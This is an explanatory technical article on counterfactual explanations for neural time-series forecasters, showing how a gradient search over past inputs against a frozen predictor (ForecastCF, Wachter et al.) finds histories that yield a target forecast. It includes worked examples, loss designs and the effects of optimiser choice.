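# Explaining sequence predictions by optimising alternative past inputs

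## What the search does and the terms it uses

A sequence predictor is a model that uses an ordered series of past values to forecast the next ones. Retailers use such models to forecast demand, hospitals to forecast blood pressure, and grid operators to forecast load. Many are neural networks with too many weights for anyone to explain a forecast by inspecting them. One way to explain a single forecast is to leave the network unchanged, choose a different forecast, and search for past inputs that would have produced it.

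*Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Miliou and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a shop has 14 days of sales for one product and a trained network forecasts the next 12. The shop would have preferred a rising forecast, so the search looks for 14 days of sales that would have made the same network forecast growth. The series it finds is lower than the real one in the first week and higher from about day 9 onwards. Wang and colleagues interpret this as advice to charge a higher price early on and run a marketing campaign later. That advice assumes that the pattern in the network is also a cause of real sales, which the search does not test.

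The *fixed predictor* is the trained network, a sequence model whose weights do not change during the search. Its input, the 14 days in order, is the *history*, and the 12 days it forecasts are the *horizon*. The predictor is a function $f$ that maps a history $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ to $T$ numbers, one for each step of the horizon. Here $d = 14$ and $T = 12$. A *counterfactual history*, $x'$, is an altered history for which the fixed predictor gives the chosen outcome. For a forecaster, that outcome is usually a *target band*, a lower and an upper bound for each step of the horizon, because requiring twelve exact numbers would be needlessly strict.

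Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026) describe the task in *ConTex* as a "local constrained inverse problem". The search only needs to find one input, close to the recorded history, whose forecast falls within the band. It does not try to invert $f$ for every possible forecast, which would be hopeless because many histories can lead to the same forecast.

### How an old input reaches the forecast

A change on day 2 can alter the forecast only if the network keeps some information about day 2 until it produces the forecast. Recurrent networks and transformers do this differently.

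A recurrent network processes the history one step at a time. It keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers, and at each step computes a new state from the old one and the latest input. By day 14, the network can use the sales of day 2 only through what remains of them in the hidden state, which holds the past "in compressed form" (Butz, Bilkey and colleagues, 2018, *Learning, Planning, and Control in a Monolithic Neural Event Inference Architecture*). Plain recurrent networks are poor at retaining old inputs. *Pastprop-RNN* (Baptista, Baghoussi and colleagues, 2021) repeats the usual estimate that they fail to learn relationships that span more than five to ten steps. The standard remedy is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which adds a memory cell with gates. The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply what enters the cell, what stays in it and what leaves it. A trace of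 day 2 can last almost intact until day 14 if the forget gate, which controls what stays, remains near 1, but a single step with that gate near 0 erases the trace.

A transformer processes the whole history at once instead of keeping a running state. Each input carries a code for its place in the order. In each layer, an operation called attention computes, for every position, a set of weights over the positions it can draw on, then adds a weighted sum of their contents to its own. Day 2 can therefore affect the forecast in a single step, however long ago it was, provided the attention weight on it is not close to zero.

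Gradients pass backward through the same connections that carry information forward. If an LSTM's gates have closed on day 2, the derivative of the forecast with respect to day 2 is also close to zero, so a gradient search will barely change that day. With the weights fixed, this correctly reflects how the predictor responds to small changes to this history, but a large enough change might open the gates.

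### The input gradient

Training a network takes a loss, a single number for how wrong the output is, and works backwards from it. Backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer and yields the derivative of the loss with respect to every quantity that went into it. Training uses the derivatives for the weights. But the inputs went into the loss as well, and the same backward pass can carry on for one more step and deliver their derivatives. These are the *input gradient*. In 2017 Otte, Schmitt and colleagues, in *Inferring Adaptive Goal-Directed Behavior within Recurrent Neural Networks*, wrote it out for a recurrent network:

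$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{t}} = \sum_{h} w_{ih}\,\delta_h^{t}$$

Here $x_i^t$ is input $i$ at time $t$, $w_{ih}$ is the weight that connects it to hidden unit $h$, and $\delta_h^t$ is the error signal at that unit, which has already come back through all the later time steps. The two procedures then differ only in what they update, with $\eta$ as the step size:

$$\text{training: } w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \qquad\qquad \text{search: } x' \leftarrow x' - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'}$$

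A predictor with two inputs shows how the weight gradient differs from the input gradient. Its forecast is $0.2x_1 + 0.7x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are sales on two past days. If both are 10, the forecast is 9. Suppose the target is 12 and the loss is the squared error, $(9-12)^2 = 9$. The weight gradient is $-6 \times (10, 10)$, or $-60$ for each weight. The input gradient is $-6 \times (0.2, 0.7)$, or $-1.2$ for the first day and $-4.2$ for the second. One search step with $\eta = 0.1$ moves the sales to 10.12 and 10.42 and the forecast to about 9.32. Further steps bring the sales to roughly 11.1 and 14.0 and the forecast to 12, while the weights stay at 0.2 and 0.7.

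Training on the same error would have left the sales at 10 and raised both weights by the same amount. This would have changed the predictor, and with it the forecasts for every other product in the shop, so it would not have explained the original forecast. The input gradient keeps the same direction throughout the search in this linear case, but in a deep network it changes as the history changes, so the search has to recompute it at every step.

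### The objective of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell

The method comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who arrived at it through data-protection law. They wanted an explanation that a refused loan applicant could use without understanding the algorithm. Their specimen is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. To compute such statements they set two problems next to each other. The first is ordinary training, which looks for the weights $w$ that fit labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$, with a penalty $\rho(w)$ on the weights:

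$$\arg\min_{w}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i), y_i\big) + \rho(w)$$

The second holds $w$ fixed and looks for an input:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x_i, x')$$

The squared term measures how far the output is from the new target $y'$, and $d$ measures how far the altered input has moved from the original. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the squared term relative to $d$. In practice they solve for $x'$, raise $\lambda$, and solve again until the output is close enough to the target. Many later authors attach the weight to the other term. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026), for instance, writes the general objective as a target loss plus $\lambda$ times a regulariser. A larger $\lambda$ then holds the input closer to the original, whereas in the 2017 version it pushes the output harder towards the target. Anyone comparing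 values of $\lambda$ across papers has to check which term it multiplies.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes and dividing each by how much that feature normally varies:

$$d(x_i, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_{i,k} - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$ across the data, a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort. A change to a volatile feature therefore adds less to the distance than an equal change to a steady one. Using absolute differences also tends to produce solutions that alter few features. In the two-day example, the solution above, which raises both days, has the smallest squared distance. If both days have equal spread, the solution with the smallest absolute distance leaves the first day at 10 and raises the second to about 14.3. Both histories give a forecast of 12.

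The objective has many solutions, and the choice of distance determines which one the search returns. This choice can have large effects. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With plain squared distance, and with race confined to its two recorded codes, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have, and an exam score of 20.6. When they divided each squared change by that feature's standard deviation, keeping the network, student and target the same, it returned 2.9 and 34.1. A reader who saw only one of these answers would conclude that either grades or the exam drives the prediction,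 depending on which answer they saw.

Most work applying this objective to time series has dealt with classifiers, which label a whole series. Schlegel and Seidl (2026) survey that work in *What-If Explanations Over Time* and list forecasting among the directions for future research. Voets and colleagues count ForecastCF, an algorithm by Wang and colleagues, among the first for forecasters. It differs from the 2017 method in one respect, which is that its loss has no distance term and the search simply starts from the recorded history.

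### Altered inputs and attribution scores

The more common way to explain a forecast is attribution, which gives each input a score for its share in the output. In the two-day example, a natural score is weight times value, which gives the first day 2 and the second 7. These scores rank the days correctly and explain where the forecast of 9 came from, but they don't show a level of sales, such as 14, that would have raised the forecast to 12. Voets and colleagues call attribution retrospective for this reason. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for classifiers, between finding the features associated with a decision and showing how the decision responds when the input changes.

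In a linear model, the weights give both the attribution scores and the change in input needed to move the forecast. In a network with gates or attention, a score computed at the recorded history describes the predictor there, and the slope may be quite different a few units of sales away. The search runs the predictor on the altered history $x'$, so a reader can check its answer by feeding $x'$ to the network and seeing whether the forecast lands in the band. Attribution scores have no comparable test. Wachter and colleagues also criticise a related family of explanations, simple models fitted around a single decision, because their estimates of a variable's importance can vary widely even when there is only one variable.

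Attribution has the clear advantage of scoring every input, however, whereas a counterfactual history gives no information about the inputs it leaves unchanged. The solution that raises only the second day does not show that the first day is irrelevant, because the first day has a weight of 0.2 in the formula. In the less artificial case of the law-school network, the counterfactuals changed race for black students but not for white students, even though the same network, with the same dependence on race, had scored them all. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a changed attribute is evidence that the decision depends on it, but that an unchanged attribute is not evidence either way.

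### The same gradients put to other ends

Engineers had already been optimising the inputs of trained networks for other purposes. Otte and colleagues used the method to steer a simulated craft with two thrusters. They trained an LSTM to predict the craft's motion, then gave it a goal position and a tentative series of thrust commands. The network predicted where those commands would take the craft, and the difference between the predicted and desired positions was backpropagated through time to adjust the commands. After 30 rounds of adjustment, the craft executed the first command and the cycle began again. In open space, looking six to eight steps ahead worked best, and the craft reached its targets with an error below 0.001 in a room two units high. Plain recurrent networks predicted too poorly for precise control. *Scalable Planning with Tensorflow for Hybrid Nonlinear Domains* (2017)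 applies the same kind of input optimisation to planning problems where the equations of the system are known, and *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models* (2019) replaces those equations with a trained network and freezes its weights.

A planner alters future inputs, so it can carry out the changes it finds. Changes to a sales history cannot be carried out, because those days are over. Butz and colleagues extended the steering work to the past, but their system leaves the recorded positions and commands unchanged. It sends its recent prediction errors back 20 steps to revise the hidden state at the start of that window, along with an input that marks which of three vehicles it is driving. A counterfactual search instead alters the recorded inputs, which changes the hidden state as a result.

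Pastprop, the method of Baptista and colleagues, does rewrite the record, with the aim of better training. Their motivating case is a product that goes out of stock. The recorded sales drop to nothing while demand carries on, and a network trained on those figures learns the wrong lesson. Pastprop therefore lets the input gradient correct the training series while the weight gradient trains an LSTM on it. Because the weights move as well, there is no fixed predictor here and the corrected series does not explain any particular forecast. (Altmeyer and colleagues also use both gradients in training, but in turns: an inner loop alters inputs while the weights stand still, and an outer loop then updates the weights.)

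On series from two forecasting competitions, the most selective of three variants cut the average squared error from 0.101 to 0.049, while the other two did slightly worse than an ordinary LSTM. On a benchmark of series with anomalies, the selective variant was the weakest of the three. Baptista and colleagues also tested other forecasting methods on the corrected series. LSTMs trained on them improved by 2.5 to 6.6 per cent, perhaps partly because they started from the same initial weights as the networks that had made the corrections. Of two classical statistical methods, exponential smoothing hardly changed and ARIMA got worse by up to half a per cent. If the corrections had recovered the true demand, all three methods should have improved. Baptista and colleagues infer that Pastprop changes whatever disturbs the LSTM, which need not be an error in the data.

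## Setting a target and running the search

The input gradient is the derivative of a loss, so the user has to express the desired outcome as a loss function before the search can start. The form of that function depends on the type of output the predictor gives. An alarm system outputs a probability, a heart-rate estimator outputs a single number, and a sales forecaster outputs a series of values over the whole forecast horizon.

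### Losses for events and single values

Sulem, Donini and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, explain networks that score each moment of a series between 0 and 1 for how abnormal it is. A score above a threshold $\theta$ raises an alarm. Their counterfactual is an altered version of the suspicious stretch, ten time steps long in their experiments, on which every score stays below $\theta$. The part of their loss that deals with the score is a hinge:

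$$L_{\text{event}} = \max\big(0,\ f(x') - c\big)$$

This loss falls by the same amount as the score until the score reaches $c$, and is zero from there down. If $c$ equalled $\theta$, the gradient would vanish just as the score reached the threshold, and the search could stall there, so $c$ should be slightly lower. Sulem and colleagues set $c = 0$. The loss is then the score itself, and minimising it keeps lowering the score after the alarm has stopped, until two penalties balance it, one on the distance from the original stretch and one on jumps between neighbouring values. To make an event more likely, the search can use the reversed loss $\max(0,\ c - f(x'))$.

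Hinge loss also works for classifiers. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a survey, pairs it with class targets and squared error with numerical ones. Hinge loss is the default in InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_tensorflow2*, part of the DiCE program, which generates several counterfactuals at once. Squared error with a target probability of 1 would also flip the class, but the search would keep altering the history long after the flip, because a probability of 0.99 has a lower loss than 0.6 even though both give the same label.

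Most networks produce probabilities with a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its derivative is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$, so a search that tries to make an unlikely event likely starts with a very small gradient. Computing the loss on the number that goes into the sigmoid, rather than on the probability, removes the factor $p(1-p)$ from the gradient.

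When the forecast is a single number, the natural loss is the squared error $(\hat{y} - y')^2$, where $\hat{y}$ is the forecast for the altered history and $y'$ is the target. In *EvoMorph*, Ceylan, Tabin and colleagues (2026) study networks that estimate heart rate, breathing rate or blood oxygen from a wearable device's light sensor, and they set the target as a range of acceptable estimates instead of an exact value. They search with an evolutionary algorithm, which combines and mutates candidate signals over many generations and keeps the better ones. This algorithm needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients, so a range can serve as the target whether or not the search uses gradients.

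When the target is a path, each step of the horizon can have its own weight. Kinjo (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, uses

$$L_{\text{path}} = \sum_{t} w_t\,\big(\hat{y}_t - y'_t\big)^2 + \lambda\, d$$

where $\lambda\,d$ is the usual distance penalty. Equal weights ask for the whole path, and a weight of 1 on the last step with 0 elsewhere asks only for the final value. In one of Kinjo's simulations, on a series that averages about zero, the target was 2 at every step. With equal weights the search ended with a weighted squared error of about 1.10, and with all the weight on the last step it ended at 0.21. The weights sum to 1 in both cases and the penalty was the same, so the figures are comparable.

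The search could not reduce some of the error under equal weights. Kinjo alters outside variables, such as advertising, and each of them acts one step later, so no altered value can affect the earliest step in the sum. Anyone setting a path as the target should check that every step with a positive weight depends on some input that the search is allowed to change.

### Losses for bands and trends

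A band needs a loss that is zero inside and grows outside. The most direct choice is the squared violation. With lower bound $\alpha_t$ and upper bound $\beta_t$,

$$L_{\text{band}} = \sum_t \max(0,\ \alpha_t - \hat{y}_t)^2 + \max(0,\ \hat{y}_t - \beta_t)^2$$

Its gradient shrinks to nothing as the forecast nears the edge, so plain gradient descent creeps towards the bound from outside and may never cross it. Voets and colleagues avoid this with two terms. They first express each forecast as a distance from the middle of the band, in units of half its width:

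$$\delta_t = \frac{\hat{y}_t - (\alpha_t+\beta_t)/2}{(\beta_t-\alpha_t)/2}$$

The edges of the band then lie at $\delta_t = -1$ and $\delta_t = +1$ for every step, however wide the band is. The loss has two terms. The first is the average of $|\delta_t|$, which pulls every forecast towards the middle of the band. The second approximates the share of steps that miss the band. An exact count would be useless for gradient descent, because it stays constant until a forecast crosses an edge and then jumps. The second term therefore uses a smooth step, $\sigma(\kappa(|\delta_t|-1))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\kappa$ sets the steepness. The first term has weight 0.2 and the second has weight 1. The loss was designed to train a generator, a second network that outputs altered histories directly, but a separate search could also use it.

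A separate loss can target a trend. If $g$ is the desired rise over the horizon, minimising $(\hat{y}_T - \hat{y}_1 - g)^2$ pushes the forecast towards that rise without constraining its level. Wang and colleagues and Voets and colleagues both tilt the band instead, which constrains the level as well as the slope. A tilted band requires growth only when its last lower bound is higher than its first upper bound. If the band runs from 9–11 at the first step to 10–12 at the last, for example, a flat forecast of 10.5 stays inside it throughout.

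ForecastCF, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues, builds its bands from the recorded history with five settings. A *centre* $c(x)$ summarises the history as its median, mean, maximum, minimum or last value. A *shift* $s$ moves the start of the band up or down by a fraction of the centre. The width depends on $fr$, which multiplies the history's standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. At the first step of the horizon the bounds are

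$$\alpha_1 = c(x)\,\big(1 + s - fr\,\sigma(x)\big), \qquad \beta_1 = c(x)\,\big(1 + s + fr\,\sigma(x)\big)$$

The fourth setting, $cp$, is the desired percentage change by the end of the horizon, and the fifth is the order of the polynomial that joins the start to the end. An order of 1 gives straight lines.

If a history has a median of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where the training data run from 0 to 1, then with no shift and $fr = 1$ the band starts at 0.45 to 0.55. A change of 10 per cent should raise both bounds by 0.05, to 0.50 and 0.60. Wang and colleagues' printed formula for the last step adds $c(x)(1+s+cp)$ to the starting bounds, which would give 1.00 and 1.10. It also contradicts their remark that $cp = 0$ gives two horizontal bounds. Adding $c(x) \cdot cp$ agrees with the remark and is probably what they meant. Even with that correction, the band does not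 enforce growth, since a flat forecast of 0.52 stays within it although the target is nominally a 10 per cent increase.

The band's width is also proportional to its centre. A second history with the same standard deviation but a median of 0.1 would get a band from 0.09 to 0.11, a fifth as wide as the first. This would make the target harder to reach for no reason a user would have in mind.

A variant adds a floor for the lower bound and a ceiling for the upper bound. Wang and colleagues intend it for patients whose blood pressure should move to a new level and then stay there. In their main experiments, they use the median as the centre, set the shift to zero, and tune the width separately for each dataset.

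### Bounds from the history and bounds from outside

Voets and colleagues object to such bands because the target depends on the series that the search is supposed to change. Suppose one shop typically sells 20 units a day and another sells 200. A target of 10 per cent growth is 22 units for the first and 220 for the second, so both searches need only a small change. A fixed target of 150 would be a large increase for the small shop and a decrease for the big one. In their view, taking the bounds from the history partly adapts the objective instead of altering the input, which obscures how hard the outcome is to reach.

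This objection is strong when someone is comparing methods or has a threshold that doesn't depend on the history, such as the capacity of a power line. It is weaker for the retailer who wants to know what 10 per cent growth in this shop would have taken, because that question calls for a relative target.

Voets and colleagues set fixed bounds using percentiles of the predictor's own forecasts over a dataset. For flat targets, they first place the band in the common range and choose its width so that about half of the forecast steps from existing samples already fall inside it. They then move the band up to rarer levels. For rising targets, they keep the width and take slopes from the upper percentiles. The same percentile can give targets of very different rarity on different datasets. With a simple linear forecaster, 4.8 per cent of forecast steps from existing samples fell inside a flat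 band at the 95th percentile on a dataset of cash-machine withdrawals, compared with 0.5 per cent on electricity use.

Bounds from either origin have to stay fixed once the search begins. ForecastCF computes them from the recorded history and then treats them as constants. If the code recalculated the median from the altered history at every step, the search could succeed by moving the band towards the forecast.

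### ForecastCF step by step

With the predictor's weights frozen and the bounds in place, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Copy the recorded history $x$ into a working version $x^*$.
2. Run the predictor on $x^*$ to get a forecast $\hat{y}_t$ for each step of the horizon.
3. Give each step a mask value $v_t$: 0 if its forecast lies inside the band and 1 if it lies outside.
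4. Compute the loss over the steps outside the band, and backpropagate it through the predictor to $x^*$.
5. Change $x^*$ with one update of the optimiser Adam, and run the predictor again.
6. Go back to step 3, unless every forecast now lies inside the band or the search has reached its step limit.

Wang and colleagues allow up to 100 steps with a step size of 0.001, values they chose after trying several. The algorithm returns $x^*$ whether it succeeds or runs out of steps, so the user has to check which happened.

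The loss for the steps outside the band adds the distances to both bounds. The paper prints these distances as plain norms, but the derivative that follows is the derivative of squares, and the difference matters. With absolute distances, the sum $|\hat{y}_t - \alpha_t| + |\beta_t - \hat{y}_t|$ has the same value everywhere between the bounds, so it favours no point inside the band. With squares, and with $m_t$ as the middle of the band,

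$$(\hat{y}_t - \alpha_t)^2 + (\hat{y}_t - \beta_t)^2 = 2\,(\hat{y}_t - m_t)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\beta_t - \alpha_t)^2$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so only twice the squared error to the middle of the band contributes to the gradient. Its derivative is $4(\hat{y}_t - m_t)$. The search therefore pushes the forecast towards the middle, and the mask sets this gradient to zero once the forecast crosses the edge. Just outside the edge the gradient is still clearly nonzero, so the forecast crosses instead of slowly approaching the bound, as it does with the squared violation.

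The mask makes the loss fall in jumps, because a forecast just outside the band contributes at least $(\beta_t-\alpha_t)^2$ and a forecast inside it contributes nothing. The steps of the horizon also share the same inputs, so a change that brings day 5 into the band can push day 4 out. The mask then restores day 4's part of the loss, and the next update may undo some of the gain on day 5. The algorithm does not rule out such a cycle, which would continue until the step limit.

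Adam keeps two running averages for each past input. If $g$ is the current gradient for that input and $k$ counts the updates, the standard version is

$$m \leftarrow \gamma_1 m + (1-\gamma_1)\,g, \qquad s \leftarrow \gamma_2 s + (1-\gamma_2)\,g^2$$

$$x^* \leftarrow x^* - \eta\,\frac{m/(1-\gamma_1^{\,k})}{\sqrt{s/(1-\gamma_2^{\,k})} + \epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is the average gradient (not the middle of the band), and $s$ is the average squared gradient. Both start at zero, and dividing by $1-\gamma^k$ corrects for that. Wang and colleagues use the defaults of the Keras software library, which are $\gamma_1 = 0.9$, $\gamma_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$.

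Their printed pseudocode differs from this in several ways. It subtracts the new terms in both averages, which makes $s$ negative at the first update, so its square root is not real. It also multiplies the step by the gradient a second time, omits the two corrections, and computes each input from its neighbour's value instead of its own. The experiments presumably used the library's optimiser, so these errors would affect only readers who implement the method from the paper.

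### A search by hand

A predictor with one hidden number is small enough to follow on paper. At each step it halves what it holds and adds the new input:

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

The history has three values and the forecast is $h_3$. Written out in full, the forecast is

$$h_3 = 0.25\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + x_3$$

The recorded history $(4, 2, 1)$ gives $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$. The target is the single value 5.625, and the loss is squared error.

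The input gradient of the forecast is $(0.25,\ 0.5,\ 1)$. The squared error contributes a factor of $2(3 - 5.625) = -5.25$, so the gradient of the loss is $(-1.3125,\ -2.625,\ -5.25)$. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 subtracts a tenth of this, which raises the inputs by about 0.13, 0.26 and 0.53. The forecast rises to 3.69. Repeating the calculation gives the following path.

| Updates | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Forecast |
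|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.13 | 2.26 | 1.53 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 4.23 | 2.46 | 1.91 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 4.57 |
| 10 | 4.48 | 2.95 | 2.90 | 5.50 |
| limit | 4.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.625 |

Every update closes 26.25 per cent of the remaining gap, so the changes get smaller as the forecast nears the target. The search settles at $(4.5,\ 3,\ 3)$.

The newest input has moved by 2, the middle one by 1 and the oldest by 0.5. Gradient descent moves each input in proportion to its effect on the forecast. The predictor halves $x_1$ twice before the forecast, so raising $x_1$ by one unit changes the forecast by only a quarter as much as raising $x_3$ by one unit. Adam rescales every input separately, so it spreads the changes differently. Raising $x_1$ alone to 14.5 would also give a forecast of 5.625.

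Kinjo found the same fading in a simulated series that carries over 0.6 of its value from one step to the next. In 196 searches along the series, the average change to the stronger of two outside variables was 1.716 one step back, 0.998 two steps back and 0.580 three steps back. The change shrinks to about 0.58 of its size with each further step back, close to the carry-over of 0.6.

The pattern need not hold in other models. When Kinjo let the outside variables enter as squares, the average changes were all near zero and their spread hardly varied with age. A square grows as its input moves away from zero in either direction, so a search for a higher forecast raises positive values and lowers negative ones, and these changes cancel in the average. With real data on monthly internet searches for sake, the average change to searches for Japanese cuisine was larger two months back (1.81) than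 in the latest month (1.33).

### What keeps the altered history close

The squared error in the example does not depend on the original history, $(4, 2, 1)$. It is zero for any of the infinitely many histories that satisfy $0.25x_1 + 0.5x_2 + x_3 = 5.625$. Gradient descent found the one nearest to the original, at a straight-line distance of 2.29. This is because it started from the original history and, in a linear model, always moves in the same direction, which is the shortest way to the set of solutions.

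If the same search starts from $(0, 0, 0)$, it ends at about $(1.07,\ 2.14,\ 4.29)$. The forecast is again 5.625, but the distance from the recorded history is 4.40. Wachter and colleagues start each run from different random values, to avoid getting stuck in a poor local minimum, and keep the best result. This works because the distance term in their objective pulls every run back towards the original. ForecastCF lacks that term, and its results stay close to the original mainly because the search starts there, so a random start would remove most of that closeness.

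Stopping early is the other source. Suppose a band from 5 to 6.25, whose middle is again 5.625, replaces the single target. ForecastCF's squared loss has twice the gradient of the ordinary squared error, so with plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.05, the search follows the path in the table. After five updates, the history is $(4.39,\ 2.78,\ 2.56)$ and the forecast is 5.05, just inside the band. The search stops there, at a distance of 1.79. Continuing to the middle would have increased the distance to 2.29.

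The step limit has a similar effect. When an input's gradient stays steady, Adam moves that input by about $\eta$ at each update, whatever the gradient's size. A hundred updates of 0.001 therefore shift it by roughly 0.1, a tenth of the range of the training data after Wang and colleagues' scaling. With these settings, the search may fail to meet a target that requires larger changes, even when some input history would produce the target prediction.

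In a deep network, the gradient changes direction during the search, so the first valid history the search reaches may not be the nearest to the original. Adding a distance term helps but does not guarantee finding the nearest one. Kinjo notes that a linear model with a squared distance penalty has exactly one best solution, but that a unique best solution is generally hard to guarantee for neural networks.

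Sulem and colleagues also begin at the recorded window, but they continue searching after the first success. They run 1,000 updates, collect every version that the detector no longer flags, and keep up to 100 of them, spaced evenly along the search path. The user then sees the range of changes that would avoid a flag, whereas ForecastCF would return a single history from the edge of that range.

### Long histories and vanishing gradients

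In the three-input example, the gradient halves with each step further back. Over a 14-day sales history, the same predictor would give the oldest day a derivative of $0.5^{13}$, or about 0.0001. With 100 inputs, gradient descent would put 99.9 per cent of the total squared change into the last five, and the other 95 would look almost unchanged in a plot.

Recurrent networks behave like this in general, because the derivative with respect to an old input is a product with one factor for every step since:

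$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

If the factors are mostly smaller than 1 in size, the product shrinks towards zero, which is called a *vanishing gradient*. If they are above 1, the product explodes. With a factor of 1.1 per step, an input 99 steps back has more than 12,000 times the influence of the newest input, so the search mainly changes inputs from the distant past. In an LSTM, the factors along the memory cell are the forget gates' values. Values of 0.99 leave 37 per cent of the gradient after 100 steps, whereas values of 0.9 leave less than 0.003 per cent.

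A tiny input gradient during the search can have two causes. The old input may have almost no effect on the prediction, as in the halving predictor, in which case the search correctly leaves the past unchanged. Or the predictor may respond to large changes in the old input but not to small ones, like an LSTM whose gates have closed.

A one-unit network shows how the second case arises. Let $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1} + x_t)$, where tanh maps any number to a value between $-1$ and 1. With steady inputs of about 0.88, $h$ settles at 0.95, where the curve is almost flat and each step multiplies the gradient by less than 0.1. The derivative of the forecast with respect to an input two steps earlier is about 0.0009. Based on this derivative, lowering that input by 5 should reduce the forecast by less than 0.005, but running the network with the lower input gives a forecast of 0.65, a fall of 0.30. A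 gradient search would have barely changed this input, although a large change to it has a large effect.

The gradient does not distinguish the two cases, but it can help to change the old input by a large amount, within the range the data allow, and run the predictor again. If the forecast changes, the search has missed something the model uses. If several such changes leave the forecast the same, forgetting is the more likely explanation, although old inputs may still matter in combination.

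### Predictors that reuse their own forecasts

Some forecasters output the whole horizon at once. Others predict one step, append the forecast to the history, and then predict the next. With these models, the input gradient for a late step must also pass back through all the earlier forecasts.

The halving predictor can run in this way. Its first forecast is $h_3 = 3$. Feeding that back as the fourth input gives $h_4 = 0.5 \times 3 + 3 = 4.5$, and another round gives 6.75. The input gradient also grows by a factor of 1.5 each time, from $(0.25,\ 0.5,\ 1)$ for the first forecast to $(0.375,\ 0.75,\ 1.5)$ for the second. The hidden state contributes 0.5 of that factor and the fed-back forecast contributes 1. Software that treats the fed-back forecast as a constant would leave out its contribution, so the gradient for the second forecast would be a third of its true size. Feeding forecasts back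 therefore makes the effect of a small change to the history grow along the horizon, even though the hidden state alone would halve that effect at each step.

Kinjo's searches depend on this feedback. They alter outside variables over a recent window and replace the series' own recorded values in that window with the model's forecasts. If a model looks back only one step and the recorded values are kept, only the last alteration can affect the forecast. For example, advertising three weeks ago affects today's sales only through sales in the weeks between, which would stay at their recorded values.

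Errors accumulate, though, because each forecast is affected by the errors in earlier ones. Kinjo gives this as one reason to keep the window short, and adds that a long window would introduce many more variables and that advice about what a firm should have done ten years ago is of limited use.

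## How optimisation settings change the history found

A gradient search requires the user to choose an optimiser, a learning rate (the step size $\eta$), a step limit, a starting point, a stopping rule and perhaps a weight for a distance penalty. Different choices can produce different valid counterfactual histories, even when the predictor, forecast and target stay the same. The three-input predictor from the last section shows how this happens, and a reader can work out every result by hand.

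### One target, three explanations

The predictor computes $0.25x_1 + 0.5x_2 + x_3$. The recorded history $(4, 2, 1)$ gives a forecast of 3 and the target is 5.625, so the forecast has to rise by 2.625.

| Method | Change in $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Altered history | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.5, 1, 2 | (4.5, 3, 3) | 1.125 + 1.5 + 3 = 5.625 |
| Adam | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | (5.5, 3.5, 2.5) | 1.375 + 1.75 + 2.5 = 5.625 |
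| Smallest total absolute change | 0, 0, 2.625 | (4, 2, 3.625) | 1 + 1 + 3.625 = 5.625 |

Adam raises all three inputs equally because it divides each input's average gradient by the typical size of that gradient. Let $g = (0.25,\ 0.5,\ 1)$ be the gradient of the forecast. At every update, the gradient of the loss for input $i$ is $g_i$ times a number that is the same for all three inputs. The averages in Adam's update are therefore $g_i M$ and $g_i^2 S$, with the same $M$ and $S$ for every input, and $g_i$ cancels apart from its sign:

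$$\frac{g_i M}{\sqrt{g_i^2 S}} = \pm\frac{M}{\sqrt{S}}$$

The three inputs move together until each has risen by $2.625 / 1.75 = 1.5$, where 1.75 is the sum of the three weights.

Each row of the table shows the closest valid history by one measure. Gradient descent finds the history with the smallest straight-line distance (2.29), Adam finds the one whose largest single change is smallest (1.5), and the last row has the smallest total change (2.625). Calling a counterfactual history the closest therefore means little without naming the measure.

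If the inputs are sales on three days, the first result looks like growth that builds up, the second like a uniform lift and the third like a spike on the last day. Only the first is proportional to the predictor's memory, which halves with every step back. Adam's result doesn't show this forgetting, and the problem gets worse with a longer history. With the same predictor, the update rule given earlier and $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$, the first update would move an input 25 steps back more than half as far as the newest one, although its effect on the forecast is over 30 million times smaller.

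In a deep network the gradients change during the search, so Adam does not change every input by exactly the same amount. It steadily moves an input whose gradient keeps the same sign, even if the gradient is tiny, but hardly moves one whose gradient keeps changing sign, because the positive and negative gradients cancel in Adam's running average. The size of an edit therefore depends more on how consistent the gradient was than on how strong it was.

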